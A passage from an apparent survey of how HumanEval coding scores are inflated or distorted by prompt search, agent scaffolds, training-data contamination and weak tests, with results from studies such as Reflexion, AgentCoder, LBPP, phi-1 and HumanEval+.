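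The remedy is to score the chosen prompt on held-out items, which played no part in choosing it. Noise is as likely to lower the new score as to raise it, so the expected score equals the true one. Rerunning the winning prompt on the same 164 items removes the luck in the model's sampling, but the prompt may also happen to suit those items, and that advantage would return on every run.

Prochemy searched for prompts using 20 problems from outside HumanEval, so it did not tune them directly on the benchmark's items. However, Ye and colleagues compared versions of the method on HumanEval, which could have biased its scores indirectly if the results influenced the final design. In that comparison, GPT-4o scored 92.1% with early stopping and 90.2% when the search always ran for ten rounds. The other three models also scored lower with the longer search. With so few search problems, the extra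 rounds may have fitted the prompts to those problems without making them better in general.

### Searches with proper held-out problems

Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026), in *From Failing to Passing*, ran a larger search on harder problems from LiveCodeBench and APPS, and did not use HumanEval. They searched for rules for rewriting the problem statement itself. One rule turns limits written in mathematical symbols into plain English. The rules are allowed to clarify what a statement already contains, but not to add facts or hints.

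The search begins with six hand-written rules and runs for ten generations. A language model receives a list of the problems that the current rules fixed and those they broke, and proposes edits. Other steps delete a rule or merge two sets. The search keeps an edited set only if it leads to at least one more solved problem than its parent on a fresh batch of 40. The researchers chose the final set using 100 problems reserved for this purpose, and tested it on 300 others.

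They also started the search with no rules. The resulting rules raised the score on the training problems but not on the test problems.

With the hand-written start, the rules did carry over. Codestral-22B, an open coding model, solved 110 of the 300 LiveCodeBench test problems unaided, and rewriting the statements of the other 190 let it solve 41 more. These counts can't be added to give a pass@1 score, because Akli and colleagues rewrote only the problems that the model had already failed. The rules had no chance to break a correct answer, and someone has to run the real tests to know which problems to rewrite. Any second attempt would also fix a few failures, but the rules did much better than one in which the model saw its own code and an error message, which fixed 15 of the 190. The study did not test a neutral rewording, which would show how much of the gain comes from the rules themselves.

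*HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) separated the stages of the search more strictly. Its optimiser uses successes and failures on one set of problems to propose changes to the prompt, and a second set determines whether to accept each change. A new prompt gets +1 for each problem it newly solves and −1 for each it newly fails, and it replaces the old one only if the average gain exceeds a fixed margin. If the benchmark is large enough, a third set is used to pick the final prompt. With GPT-5, the resulting prompts raised pass@1 by an average of 7.6 points over the initial prompt across four benchmarks of database queries and Python functions.

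This is good evidence that a search can find improvements that generalise, even for a reasoning model. But HumanEval scores might not rise as much, because its docstrings leave the model much less to guess than the four benchmarks do. Those benchmarks depend on database structures and the conventions of particular software libraries, and a general prompt can supply a lot of that information.

In *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026) searched for better prompts on the same problems they were trying to solve. They collected problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, including 18 from HumanEval+ for GPT-4o mini. The model received the errors from the benchmark's own tests, repaired its code over up to five rounds, and then wrote a new prompt meant to produce the working version directly. The researchers compared 627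 successful new prompts with the originals and derived ten guidelines. The most common changes added details of the algorithm (57% of cases) or specified the format of inputs and outputs (44%).

One MBPP problem shows why such a procedure can't produce a fair score. The original prompt asks for a function that converts a decimal number to binary and doesn't mention negative numbers. The new prompt says to write them with a minus sign in front. A tester who adds that instruction after reading the test errors is giving the model part of the answer. Programmers who want this function can still benefit from a reminder to specify how it should handle negative numbers, because they already know what they want it to do.

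Midolo and colleagues do not present the procedure as a way to score models, and they discarded changes they thought only someone who had read the tests could make. Their evidence that the guidelines are useful is a survey of 50 practitioners, 88% of whom considered it useful to specify the input and output format. The survey does not show whether models solve more new problems when prompts follow the guidelines.

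### Reflexion and its self-written tests

Unlike a fixed prompt, a scaffold can run the code and react to the result. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes its own tests from the problem description. The scaffold removes tests that aren't valid Python and keeps at most six of the rest. GPT-4 then writes the function, and the scaffold runs it on those tests. If any test fails, GPT-4 writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries again with the reflection in its prompt. The loop ends when the code passes every self-written test or the attempts run out. Only the final version goes to the hidden tests.

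This raised GPT-4's HumanEval score from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, where plain GPT-4 also scored 80.1%, Reflexion lowered the score to 77.1%.

Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the tests the model writes for itself. Of the programs that passed all of the model's tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. When a wrong program passes, the scaffold stops revising and submits it. If these rates describe the final answers, such programs lowered the score by about 1 point on HumanEval and 12 points on MBPP.

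That explains why Reflexion gained so little on MBPP, but not why it did worse than plain GPT-4. When a wrong first answer passes Reflexion's own tests, plain GPT-4 would have failed the item too. A scaffold can score below the plain model only if it replaces correct answers with wrong ones, which it does only when its tests reject correct code. Of the MBPP answers that failed Reflexion's own tests, 59% were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues consider this the less harmful kind of error, since the model may notice that a test is faulty and keep its code. The three-point drop suggests that it sometimes changed the code instead.

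Vague descriptions probably contribute to both kinds of error. If a model handles negative numbers incorrectly in the binary problem, it may make the same mistake in its tests, which then won't catch the error. HumanEval's docstrings often include examples with the expected output, which the model can copy into its tests.

The researchers also removed parts of the scaffold to see which ones mattered, using 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems translated into the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 30, and with Reflexion it solved 34. It solved 30 with tests but no written reflection, and 26 with reflection but no tests. Four problems is a small difference, but the drop to 26 makes sense because without tests the model can't check whether its code is already correct, so it keeps editing and sometimes breaks it. A weaker model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without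 Reflexion.

### AgentCoder's three agents

If a model writes the code and the tests in one conversation, a misunderstanding can end up in both. *AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the work among three "agents". The programmer is a language model told to clarify the problem, choose an algorithm, write an outline and then write the code. The test designer is the same model in a separate conversation. It is given the problem but not the code, and writes tests for ordinary inputs, edge cases and large inputs. The test executor is a Python script that runs the code on the tests and sends any errors back to the programmer, for up to five rounds.

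GPT-4 scored 96.3% with this scaffold. That is a gain of 28.7 points over the 67.6% that Huang and colleagues list for plain GPT-4, a figure they took from earlier work, and 16.2 points over the 80.1% that Shinn and colleagues measured.

Their experiments with GPT-3.5 provide a cleaner comparison:

| Setup with GPT-3.5 | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| Programmer alone | 61.0% |
| Programmer reads the designed tests, but nothing runs them | 64.0% |
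| Script runs the code on the examples in the prompt | 64.6% |
| One conversation writes both code and tests | 71.3% |
| All three agents | 79.9% |

Neither reading the tests without running them nor running the code on only the two or three examples in the prompt helped much. Most of the gain came from running the code on many new tests. Separating the two conversations also made the tests more reliable. The reference solutions passed 87.8% of the tests from the separate designer, compared with 61.0% of those from the single conversation.

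### What pass@1 means when a system tries many times

AgentCoder can write a function five times or more before it submits one, and its developers still report pass@1. Shinn and colleagues defend the same practice for Reflexion by arguing that its loop never uses the hidden tests. By that standard, pass@1 allows any number of drafts before the single submission, as long as the hidden tests play no part in them. The error-based repairs of Akli and colleagues don't qualify, because they reveal the input and expected output of the first hidden test that the code fails.

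This is a reasonable way to score a complete system, since programmers also run their code before they hand it in. It is stricter than pass@k because the scaffold has to select which version to submit.

A scaffold's score is hard to compare with a plain model's pass@1 because pass@1 comes from a single generation, so the two scores reflect different amounts of computation as well as different methods. A fairer baseline would let the plain model write as many programs as the scaffold does and choose one without seeing the hidden tests. An earlier method called CodeT does roughly this, sampling many programs and using tests the model wrote itself to pick one. In results collected by Huang and colleagues, CodeT raised the score of a version of Codex from 47.0% to 65.8% without any reflection or repair. Some of scaffolds' gains may therefore come from having several attempts and a decent way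 to choose among them.

A scaffold can also run the examples in the docstring to catch obvious errors, which is legitimate because they are part of the prompt. This would have rejected the four Codex attempts at the prime-number item that treated 1 as a prime. The item partly tests whether a plain model uses the examples, but when a scaffold runs them, it tests whether the model can fix an error it has been shown. Many real programming requests come with no examples, so a scaffold would have to rely on its own tests.

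### Nineteen models in six setups

The results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. In *Enhancing LLM Code Generation*, Ashrafi, Bouktif and Mediani (2025) also proposed a combined scaffold, but they compared its parts on 19 models, using the same prompts for each. An analyst writes a plan, a coder follows it, and a tester reviews the code for up to three rounds. A separate debugger, modelled on LDB, runs the code on the examples in the docstring. When an example fails, the debugger records the variables' values after each block of code and has the model look for the block that went wrong.

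These are the averages over all 19 models on HumanEval and HumanEval+ together:

| Setup | Mean pass@1 | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 54.1% | 8 minutes |
| Analyst and coder | 53.3% | 21 minutes |
| Analyst, coder and tester | 54.0% | 48 minutes |
| Debugger | 61.0% | 31 minutes |
| Analyst, coder and debugger | 61.7% | 38 minutes |
| All four | 61.2% | 68 minutes |

Planning and reviewing took up to six times as long and gained nothing on average. All of the improvement came from the debugger. Ashrafi and colleagues used a lenient significance threshold of 15% instead of the usual 5%, and even so the full combination was not significantly better than the debugger alone on HumanEval. (The debugger had up to ten rounds by itself and only four in the combinations, which puts the combinations at some disadvantage.)

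A few models account for much of the average gain. On HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Phi-3.5 Mini each gained about 26 points from the debugger, while the median gain was 4.9. Gemini 1.0 Pro solved only five items with the plain prompt. It reached 47.5% with the full scaffold, so it had the skill to solve more than five, and its plain answers were probably in a form that the harness could not run. If so, the scaffold mostly fixed a formatting problem. The six models that began at 84% or higher gained one to five points from the debugger.

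The scaffolds also lost more under stricter grading. The plain models scored 4.8 points lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval, and the full combination scored 7.2 points lower. Repairing code until it passes a few visible examples could produce this pattern, since the repaired code may still fail other tests. That can't be the whole explanation, because the analyst and coder lost 6.8 points without running any code.

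Ashrafi and colleagues chose LDB partly because, combined with Reflexion, it ranked first on a public HumanEval leaderboard, solving 161 of the 164 items (98.2%) with GPT-4o. The top score on a leaderboard is subject to the same selection bias as the score of the best of 27 prompts, since many groups submit many designs and report results on the same problems.

### Smaller gains for newer models

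Many of these techniques date from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, repeated several of them with GPT-4o and with o1-mini, an early reasoning model. They averaged three runs of each:

| Method | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| Written reasoning before the code | 91.5% | 94.1% |
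| AgentCoder | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| AgentCoder without running code or retrying | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| LDB | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| LDB without running code or retrying | 91.5% | 94.4% |

Adding written reasoning made almost no difference to o1-mini, which already reasons before it answers. OpenAI does not let users prompt o1-mini for a chain of reasoning, so the researchers gave it reasoning that GPT-4o had written. When the code was not run, AgentCoder's elaborate prompts did worse than the plain one for both models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the wording of the prompts matters little and that the benefit comes from real feedback. The 19-model comparison also suggests this.

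AgentCoder's gain shrank from at least 16 points with GPT-4 to 5.9 with GPT-4o and 1.2 with o1-mini. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because o1-mini already solves 93.9% of the items on its own and has only ten left to gain. But AgentCoder also removed a smaller share of failures, 61% of GPT-4o's and only 20% of o1-mini's, so it was less useful to the reasoning model. LDB removed 43% and 39%, so its smaller gain in points with o1-mini is mostly a ceiling effect. With so few failures, though, one or two items would change these percentages a lot.

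Harder problems leave more room for prompts to improve scores. On 101 LiveCodeBench problems, o1-mini scored 40.6% with a plain prompt. Ye and colleagues raised its score to 44.6% with Prochemy, while a request for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 36.6%. Each change amounts to four problems, too few to establish either effect. Lu and colleagues' 7.6-point gain with GPT-5 is stronger evidence that a good prompt can still help a reasoning model on tasks it does not already solve reliably.

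## Test problems in the training data, and models chosen for their scores

Prompts and scaffolds change how a finished model scores on HumanEval, but the benchmark can also affect the model during development. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) describes three routes: direct copies of the test problems in training data, leakage through machine-written exercises, and choosing between versions of a model by benchmark score.

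### Three routes from the test to the model

Test problems can be copied directly into training data without any bad intent. GitHub hosts OpenAI's own copy of HumanEval and many copies of its problems that other people uploaded with their code. When Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for the 164 prompts, they found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Anyone who collects GitHub code for training will pick up some of these copies unless a filter removes them. Less obviously, problems can also get in when testers send them to a company's model over the internet, the company keeps some of that traffic, and annotators later turn it into training data.

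To look for signs of memory, the researchers gave a popular commercial model only the first part of several docstrings. One item calls a string "happy" if it has at least three letters and any three consecutive letters are all different. The model received the text up to the point where it asks whether the string is happy, and supplied the rest of the definition almost word for word. Nobody could guess such an arbitrary rule, so the model had almost certainly seen the item. (Knowing the question doesn't prove that it had also memorised the answer.)

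The second route is synthetic data, meaning training examples that a language model wrote. A popular set called evol-instruct contains about 110,000 programming requests. One HumanEval problem asks for a function `x_or_y` that returns x if n is prime and y otherwise, and evol-instruct has a C++ version with the same function name and the same two examples. When Matton and colleagues at Cohere added evol-instruct to the training of one of the company's Command R models, its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its score on their own new test did not change.

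The third route can operate even when the training data contains no test problems. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and pick one. If they pick by HumanEval score, the winner's lead is partly luck, as it is for the best of 27 prompts. Part of the lead may also reflect real but narrow skill, since picking this way favours models that are good at short Python functions over those that are good at other programming work. Matton and colleagues argue that this happens but don't test it. Outsiders would struggle to test it because companies seldom publish the checkpoints they rejected.

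### Less Basic Python Problems

The new test is Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), a set of 161 problems in HumanEval's style. Annotators with competitive programming experience invented the problems or took inspiration from textbooks that are not freely available online. They also had to find problems that a strong Cohere model could not solve. Reviewers rejected about a third of the proposals.

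Matton and colleagues ran 28 models on both tests. These are some of the results:

| Model | HumanEval | LBPP | Rank on HumanEval | Rank on LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 63% | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 64% | 3 | 1 |
| Codestral 22B | 82% | 40% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 53% | 7 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% | 34% | 8 | 14 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 73% | 30% | 12 | 16 |

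Every model did worse on LBPP, but the annotators had selected for difficulty, so the drop alone is not evidence of leakage. The changes in rank are more interesting, though most reflect small differences in the number of problems solved. Claude 3 Haiku fell six places, but the models ranked eighth to fourteenth on LBPP are only six points apart, and each score has a standard error of about four points. Mistral Large's fall is harder to dismiss, because the model led GPT-4o by two points on HumanEval and trailed it by 13 points, or about 21 problems, on LBPP. Even so, leakage is only one explanation, since the top scorer among 28 models has usually been a bit lucky, and harder problems may require different skills.

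The 28 models' scores on the two tests have a correlation of about 0.92, so HumanEval still separated weak models from strong ones well. This is some evidence that its scores didn't mostly reflect leakage, if leakage affected some models much more than others. Leakage that raised every model's score by a similar amount would not have lowered the correlation.

### How much of HumanEval is in open training data

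Few companies publish their training data, so direct measurements of overlap come from open collections. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two of them for HumanEval's reference solutions: the Pile, a large mixture of text that includes GitHub code, and the Stack, a collection of openly licensed code used to train StarCoder.

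They first computed a surface match, which is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another and gives identical texts a score of 100. They slid a window the length of each solution through the files and kept the 500 closest passages. For these, they also computed a structure match with Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in programming courses. Dolos converts each program into a tree of its operations, ignoring variable names and spacing, and measures how much the trees have in common.

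Each measure catches copies that the other misses. Renaming every variable lowers the surface score but not the structural one. In one file in the Stack, someone had turned most of a solution into comments, which Python ignores, so the solution scored 91 for surface similarity but 0 for structural similarity.

Riddell and colleagues counted an item as seen if either measure reached 100. By this standard, the Pile contained 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions (20 items) and the Stack 18.9% (31 items), although the Stack's text had already been filtered for copies of HumanEval. StarCoderBase, from which BigCode made StarCoder, solved 64.5% of the 31 seen items and 22.6% of the others.

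Those items may have been easier, since common code is often easy. To check this, the researchers looked at how models trained on the other collection did on the same problems. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems whose solutions are in the Stack, compared with 33.8% of the rest. The largest CodeGen-NL model was trained on the Pile, which contains only two of those solutions. It solved 11.5% of the same 104 problems, compared with 19.6% of the whole test. The problems were evidently not easy, so StarCoderBase probably benefited from exposure to the solutions.

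The check hardly works for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions in the Pile are also in the Stack. If the two sets of matches were unrelated, they would share only about four. Riddell and colleagues' HumanEval results therefore cannot support their conclusion that the advantage on seen items is independent of difficulty.

The dates also suggest that many of the matches are not leaks. The Pile came out in 2020, the year before HumanEval, so it can't contain copies of the test. Its 20 matches must be ordinary functions that happen to resemble the solutions. At most 15 of the 31 matches in the Stack are new since the Pile, and only those are plausible copies of HumanEval. Some matches are probably false alarms, too. For an MBPP problem about counting positive numbers, Dolos gave a perfect score to a function that counts numbers that are zero or negative.

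### Rephrased copies

Searching for reference solutions can also miss leaks, because a training example may contain the same problem in other words. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, measured how much such disguised copies could raise a score. They used a language model to rewrite the HumanEval items with different wording, names and coding style, then trained Meta's CodeLlama on the results:

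| Extra training data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Items rewritten in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| Items translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Items translated into five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| Original items | 100% | 100% |

A 13-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases of the test scored 14 points higher than GPT-4, which scored 67.0% at the time.

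The usual filters would not have caught these paraphrases. They look for a run of identical text shared by the training data and the test, such as 13 words for GPT-3 or 50 characters for GPT-4. Changing a word here and there leaves no run that long. In a trial by Yang and colleagues, a ten-word filter caught every exact copy and none of the rewritten ones. Their rewriting procedure partly guaranteed this result, because it tries again whenever a detector recognises a copy. But programmers often rename variables and reword comments when they reuse code, and this can defeat such a filter too.

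Yang and colleagues proposed a better filter. It uses numerical representations of the text to find the training examples closest in meaning to each test item, then has GPT-4 judge whether any of them is the same problem. This method recognised nearly all the rewritten items. In samples of training data, it found versions of 14 HumanEval items (8.5%) in RedPajama, an open training collection, and 31 (18.9%) in the Stack. It also found 21 in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises that an OpenAI model had written. One of these matches is an exercise on adding up the numbers from 1 to n, which is hard to call a leak because nearly every beginners' course includes it.

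The jump from 36.0% to 81.1% shows how much concentrated exposure can raise a score. In a real training run, a few paraphrases would be scattered among billions of words, and later training may weaken their effect. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments in which code models saw problems with their solutions during initial training. This exposure had a large effect on the raw models but little effect after fine-tuning.

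### phi-1 and the value of practice

In June 2023, Microsoft released phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that scored 50.6% on HumanEval, well above the much larger StarCoder. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model reached 29% after training on selected code and synthetic textbooks. The rest of the gain came from about 880,000 short exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. Each was a Python function with a docstring and a solution, the same form as a HumanEval item, so the gain could reflect practice for the test or better programming ability.

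Gunasekar and colleagues first looked for 13-word overlaps between the exercises and HumanEval and found four, all false alarms. As this kind of search misses paraphrases, they then compared the meaning and structure of the code, deleted the exercises that resembled HumanEval items, and trained the model again. With the strictest definition of resemblance, they deleted about 42,500 exercises:

| HumanEval items | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder with its added comment |
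|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match in the exercises | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without one | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

Gunasekar and colleagues used their loosest definition of similarity to the test to delete 354,000 exercises, 40% of the set, and the retrained model still scored 45.1%. Most of the gain from 29% therefore did not depend on exercises that closely resembled the test. The researchers conclude that contamination does not explain phi-1's performance.

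In the table, phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder comes from the 71 items with a close match. On the other 93, it did slightly worse than StarCoder. StarCoder also did much better on the 71 items than on the rest, though it had never trained on phi-1's training exercises, so those items are probably easier or more common. The same problem complicates Riddell and colleagues' results.

The researchers also had a separate team write 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 10. Training on the exercises raised phi-1's grade on these problems from 37% to 52%, which is good evidence that it learned something beyond the test. Gunasekar and colleagues call this result significantly higher than StarCoder's 51%, but a one-point difference on 50 problems is too small to support that claim. On HumanEval, phi-1 had led by 17 points when StarCoder was tested without the added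 comment. The exercises had apparently made phi-1 better at programming, but HumanEval exaggerated how good it was compared with other models.

Later work makes this middle position more plausible. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, all of which is public. They looked for "semantic duplicates", examples that pose the same task as a test item, or a more general version of it, in different words. They found at least one for every MBPP problem they checked, though they searched only 1% of the data from initial training, along with all of the later fine-tuning data. Standard filters combined caught only 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

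They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the MBPP problems. Exact copies raised the score by 17 points on that half and by 9 points on the other half. Semantic duplicates raised it by 2 and 7 points respectively. The model did more than memorise, since it also improved on problems it had not seen. But the study paired each of its three tests with a related one (HumanEval for MBPP), and the gains mostly did not carry over to the related tests. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model gets better at one test's kind of problem without getting much better at the wider skill.

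As with Codex-S, practice of this kind may well produce a better tool for writing short functions. But it is a serious problem for comparing general programming skill, and deleting duplicates does not fully solve it. Matton and colleagues point out that the number of short, self-contained problems is limited, and that a large synthetic set may cover most of them. In that case, little in the test would be new to the model, so it hardly matters whether the model memorises or generalises.

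### Before and after a training cutoff

Models have a training cutoff, a date after which their developers collected little or no data. If leakage raises scores, a model should do better on problems from before that date. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both with a September 2021 cutoff. They mainly used problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, with 6,738 from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They also used Project Euler, a site for mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing a program.

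Newer problems might be harder, which would make a simple comparison with old ones unreliable. Roberts and colleagues therefore tested whether models did better on problems mentioned more often on GitHub, after adjusting for official difficulty. For Codeforces problems from before the training cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of mentions raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 4.5%. For later problems, it made no difference (confidence interval −1.4% to +1.4%). On Project Euler, the increase was 47.8% for problems from before the cutoff, and neither model solved any from after it.

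The result is good evidence that GPT-4 benefited from exposure to Codeforces. Popular problems may be easier for a model for some other reason, but it is hard to see why that advantage would disappear at the cutoff. Nobody can repeat the comparison on HumanEval because all its problems came out at once, two months before that cutoff. Later tests make such comparisons possible by continually adding new problems.

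### Detection without the training data

For most leading models, outsiders can only look for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on the test. These methods usually assume that a model assigns unusually high probability to text from its training data. It may also do so because the text is easy to predict or common, so a detector has to distinguish these causes from prior exposure.

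*Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a small model on half of a benchmark, then trains a classifier to distinguish the model's answers on that half from its answers on the other. The classifier uses whether the code passes its tests, how closely it resembles the reference solution and how confident the model was. Applied to StarCoder-7B, it flagged more than 65% of 108 APPS problems known to be in that model's training data. The main experiments used models with at most three billion parameters, and the method needs the probabilities of the model's tokens, which not every company provides. It also has a particular weakness on HumanEval, because it counts passing the tests as a sign of leakage, and a current model passes nearly all of them whether or not it saw the problems in training.

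Paraphrased test problems are harder to detect. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, found that older detectors were unreliable on them, sometimes doing worse than guessing. Their own method samples several answers to a question from the model and measures how much the probability it gives to its least likely words varies from answer to answer. They reason that a model that has partly memorized an answer switches between reproducing it and working it out. The method did better than the older ones on mathematics and general reasoning questions, but they did not try it on code.

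Methods for detecting test problems in training data may not work at all on reasoning models. According to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), detectors can tell when a model's early fine-tuning included test problems, but later reinforcement learning can hide the signs. Training an already advanced reasoning model on the problems with worked solutions left hardly any trace.

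An audit of a whole benchmark can combine weak signals from many items, but it needs something to compare them with. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such methods on 25 models, and 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. The best method compares the benchmark with similar text that the model has definitely not seen, but it raises false alarms when the two differ in other ways, such as style. HumanEval has no matching set of unseen problems, and new problems written by other people would probably differ in such ways.

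HumanEval is also small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest leaked share that an audit of m items would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

Here e is the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen items, in standard deviations of the unseen ones. With 164 items and a gap of one standard deviation, the smallest detectable share of leaked items is 19%, or about 32 items. With a gap of half a standard deviation, it is 39%. A detector could therefore easily miss a leak of 20 items. These figures are rough, because the formula was inaccurate at small sample sizes in all nine of the researchers' direct trials.

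Another approach is to estimate what a model would score if it had not memorized the problems. In *LNE-Blocking*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025) measure how certain the model is of its answer, then block its first choice for one or more of the opening tokens. They block more tokens when the model is more certain. A model that understands the problem should find another way to write the function. But a model can also be certain because a problem is easy, and blocking may then spoil an answer it had not memorized. The researchers check their estimates against models that they assume had not seen HumanEval. That assumption is doubtful, because Meta released one of those models, Llama 3.1, three years after the problems became public.

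### How much of a high score leakage could explain

The CodeLlama experiment shows that exposure can raise a score by 45 points. No one has shown how much it raised the score of any particular leading model, but simple arithmetic sets some limits. Suppose that a share α of the items leaked and that the model solved every one of them. If its overall score is s, its score on the remaining items is

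$$\frac{s-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which Yang and colleagues cite, found 25% of HumanEval in the training data. Even if GPT-4 solved all of those items, its overall score of 67.0% means it solved at least 56% of the others. A model that scores 95% with the same share of items leaked must have solved at least 93% of the rest. Leakage could lift a model's score from 50% to 95% only if about 90% of the items leaked.

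That much leakage is possible, since every item is on GitHub dozens of times, but it is unlikely to explain the best models' scores. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more than 60% of LBPP, a benchmark of problems that a strong model had failed to solve. They could very probably have solved most of HumanEval, which is easier, without leakage. Leakage matters more for small models with surprisingly high scores, and for gaps of a few points between leading models.

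The formula does not account for the choice of checkpoints or for practice on similar exercises, which can also raise scores on problems that never leaked. Developers could answer much of the question by letting outsiders search their training data. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that such open records are still more reliable than any statistical test.

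## Stricter grading of the same problems

Some of the programs that earn points on HumanEval are wrong. Item 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT found the common elements and sorted them, but then converted the result to a set, a Python type that does not keep its elements in order. In simplified form, it wrote this:

```python
def common(l1: list, l2: list):
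    common_elements = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(common_elements))
```

The function passes HumanEval's tests by luck, because standard Python places small whole numbers in a small set according to their remainder after division by 8, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in the right order. If both lists are [6, 8, 1], the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8], because 8 has a remainder of 0. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* to show how little the original tests check. They built HumanEval+, which keeps the 164 problems but has about 80 times as many tests.

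### How HumanEval+ gets its tests

The new tests needed inputs that were unusual enough to expose errors but still valid for the problem. Liu and colleagues first gave ChatGPT each item's reference solution and some of the existing test inputs, and asked it for more interesting ones. Three such prompts produced about 30 "seed" inputs per item. ChatGPT can follow requirements that are hard to program, such as that a string must be a palindrome, but it is too slow and expensive to write a thousand inputs for every item.

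An ordinary program therefore generated more inputs from the seeds by type-aware mutation, which makes small random changes suited to the type of data. It adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from a whole number, deletes or repeats part of a string, and removes, repeats, replaces or inserts list elements. For example, it might turn [6, 8, 1] into [6, 9, 1] or [6, 8, 1, 1]. Each valid result joins the pool and can change again. The target was 1,000 new inputs per problem.

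Some mutated inputs, such as a negative length, make no sense for the problem, and testing on them would penalise models for unspecified behaviour. The researchers wrote preconditions for 83 of the problems as assertions, such as `assert n > 0`, and discarded every input that broke one.

The software grades a model's program by running it and the reference solution on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. This avoids working out thousands of answers by hand, but the grading is only as reliable as the reference solutions, so Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all 164 of them.

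By their count, the average number of tests per item rose from 9.6 to 764.1. (Chen and colleagues gave the original average as 7.7. Most of the difference probably comes from four items, such as adding two numbers, that check more than 100 random inputs each. Without those, Liu and colleagues' average is 7.3.)

How much the extra tests help depends on how rare an error is. Suppose a program fails on a share q of the possible inputs. If the tests were independent random draws, the chance that n of them all miss the error would be

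$$(1-q)^n$$

With independent random tests, an error that affects 10% of inputs has a 35% chance of going undetected by ten tests and practically no chance with 764. An error that affects one input in a thousand still has a 47% chance of going undetected by 764 tests. The real tests are not independent, since many are slight variations of the same seed, but the calculation shows why even a very large set of tests can miss an error.

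Liu and colleagues also made a reduced version with 16.1 tests per item, which is much faster to run. They chose its tests greedily, at each step adding the one that met the most remaining requirements. The first requirement was to run every branch of the reference solution that the full set runs. The second was to detect the same planted bugs, which are copies of the reference solution with one small change, such as `<` to `<=`. The last was to detect the same wrong answers from other language models. They tried each requirement separately, with these results for GPT-4:

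| Tests | Average per item | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Chosen to run every branch | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Chosen to detect planted bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Chosen to detect other models' errors | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Chosen for all three | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Choosing tests that run every branch barely helps, because a line of code can run without its error affecting the output. Choosing tests that caught other models' errors worked best, which suggests that models tend to make the same mistakes. The reduced set caught 17 of the 20 wrong programs that the full set found. It might catch fewer of current models' errors if they differ from those of 2023.

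### Results for 26 models

Nearly every score fell. Liu and colleagues report reductions of up to 19.3% for pass@1 and up to 28.9% for pass@100. These percentages are relative to the original score and are easy to misread as percentage points. No score in their main table falls by more than 12.2 points. The difference is clear from the results for a single attempt at temperature zero:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Drop in points | Share of passing programs that failed |
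|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 12.2 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 9.8 | 13% |
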